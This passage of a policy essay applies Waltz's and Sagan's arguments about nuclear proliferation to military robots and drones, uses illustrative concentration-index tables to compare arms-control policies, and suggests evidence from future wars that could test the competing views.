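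His claim that a small force is enough to deter an attack also fails for robots. Five surviving nuclear missiles could destroy several cities, but 500 surviving ground robots could not do comparable damage. A small country with 2,000 robots can defend itself better, but it can't threaten to devastate a large neighbour. Robots can deter only by making an invasion slow and expensive, so numbers, training and terrain matter far more than they do for nuclear weapons.

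Waltz's theory also requires the victim to know whom to punish. Drones can make this difficult. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities. The Houthis claimed the attack, the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and Iran denied it. If there were only two holders, either would know who was responsible for an anonymous attack on it, but with twelve holders the victim would have eleven suspects. Ground robots should be easier to trace, because most travel only a few dozen kilometres and somebody has to launch them nearby.

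Sagan's worries apply to robots on a smaller scale, since a faulty robot may kill a few people but will not destroy a city. However, robots are cheap enough for badly organised armies and armed groups to own, and their software will fail more often than nuclear warheads go off by mistake. Suppose each holder has a 2 percent chance in any year of an accident that kills people in another country. With two holders, 96 percent of years would pass without such an accident, and with twelve, 78 percent would. But if the risk depends on the number of robots, two huge fleets could cause more accidents than twelve small ones.

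A rival's robots are probably less likely than its first nuclear bomb to provoke a preventive attack, because no single delivery of robots changes the balance of power overnight. Bombing a factory would also achieve less, because many small workshops can make robots.

On the whole, Waltz's argument gives little support to spreading robots widely, but Sagan's doubts about new holders do not show that the existing ones are safe. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that armed drones let their owners make believable threats, at little risk to themselves, against countries and groups that have none, according to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. Such threats are easier to believe than a threat to send troops, which may be a bluff because the troops could die. If this is right, two holders could be at peace with each other while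 everyone else lived under threat from them.

### Concentration in numbers

Economists measure how far a few companies dominate a market by squaring each company's share and adding the squares. The same index can measure how far a few holders dominate the ownership of military robots. It is 1 if one holder has them all and approaches 0 if many holders have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same index, so an index of 0.50 is equivalent to two equal holders.

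Suppose only two countries have robots, with 50,000 each. The index is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The table shows what happens under different policies. All the figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real fleet.

| Situation | Holders | Total robots | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two holders with 50,000 each | 2 | 100,000 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Ten more holders acquire 2,000 new robots each | 12 | 120,000 | 42% | 0.35 |
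| One of the two instead gives ten allies 2,000 of its own robots each | 12 | 100,000 | 50% | 0.34 |
| Denial cuts one of the two to 10,000 | 2 | 60,000 | 83% | 0.72 |
| A treaty caps the two at 5,000 each | 2 | 10,000 | 50% | 0.50 |
| A treaty caps all twelve at 5,000 each | 12 | 30,000 | 17% | 0.10 |

When ten newcomers acquire robots, the number of holders rises from 2 to 12, but the index falls only to 0.35, about what three equal holders would give. A government worried about accidents or untraceable attacks would consider this a serious setback, while one worried about domination by the largest powers would consider it a modest improvement.

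A policy against spread, by contrast, can increase concentration. If a government blocks the ten newcomers, the number of holders stays at two and the index stays at 0.50. If it cuts its rival's fleet to 10,000, the world has 40 percent fewer robots, but the index rises to 0.72. The more the policy shrinks the rival's fleet, the more concentrated holdings become.

A cap of 5,000 on the two original holders cuts the stock by 90 percent and leaves the index at 0.50. The balance between the two countries stays the same, but a war between them would start with far fewer robots. The cap reduces concentration only if there are smaller holders whose fleets it does not shrink, as in the last row.

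Small fleets also make cheating more rewarding. If two countries have 50,000 robots each and one hides another 5,000, its share of the combined total rises from 50 to 52 percent. If they have agreed to keep only 5,000 each, the same 5,000 hidden robots raise the cheater's share to 67 percent. Deep cuts therefore need better inspection than shallow ones, and robots are already hard to inspect.

The index has its own weakness, which is that it counts allies as separate holders. In the third row, the country that gave robots away and its ten allies together still have half of the world's robots. If they fight together, they should count as one holder, which makes the index 0.50.

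### What the next wars could show

A good test of the case for few holders would be to compare countries that bought armed robots with similar countries that tried to buy them and failed. If the buyers went on to start more fights, the case would be much stronger. A steady rise in attacks that nobody can trace, as more countries and groups acquired drones, would also support it.

The strongest support for many holders would be evidence that countries that received robots faced fewer invasions and threats than neighbours of similar size that did not. It would also help the case if wars in which only one side had drones killed more civilians than wars in which both did. Comparing the wars in Sudan and Ethiopia cannot show whether this is true, because they differ in too many other ways.

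If deaths depended on the number of machines, regardless of how many sides had them, limiting every side to a small stock would look like the best policy. Suppose Sudan's outside suppliers halved their drone deliveries to both the army and the RSF. If civilian deaths from drones then fell sharply and deaths from artillery did not rise to offset the drop, limiting quantity would clearly save lives, even with the same two holders still at war.

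Researchers cannot yet make any of these comparisons for ground robots, because only one war has involved them in large numbers.
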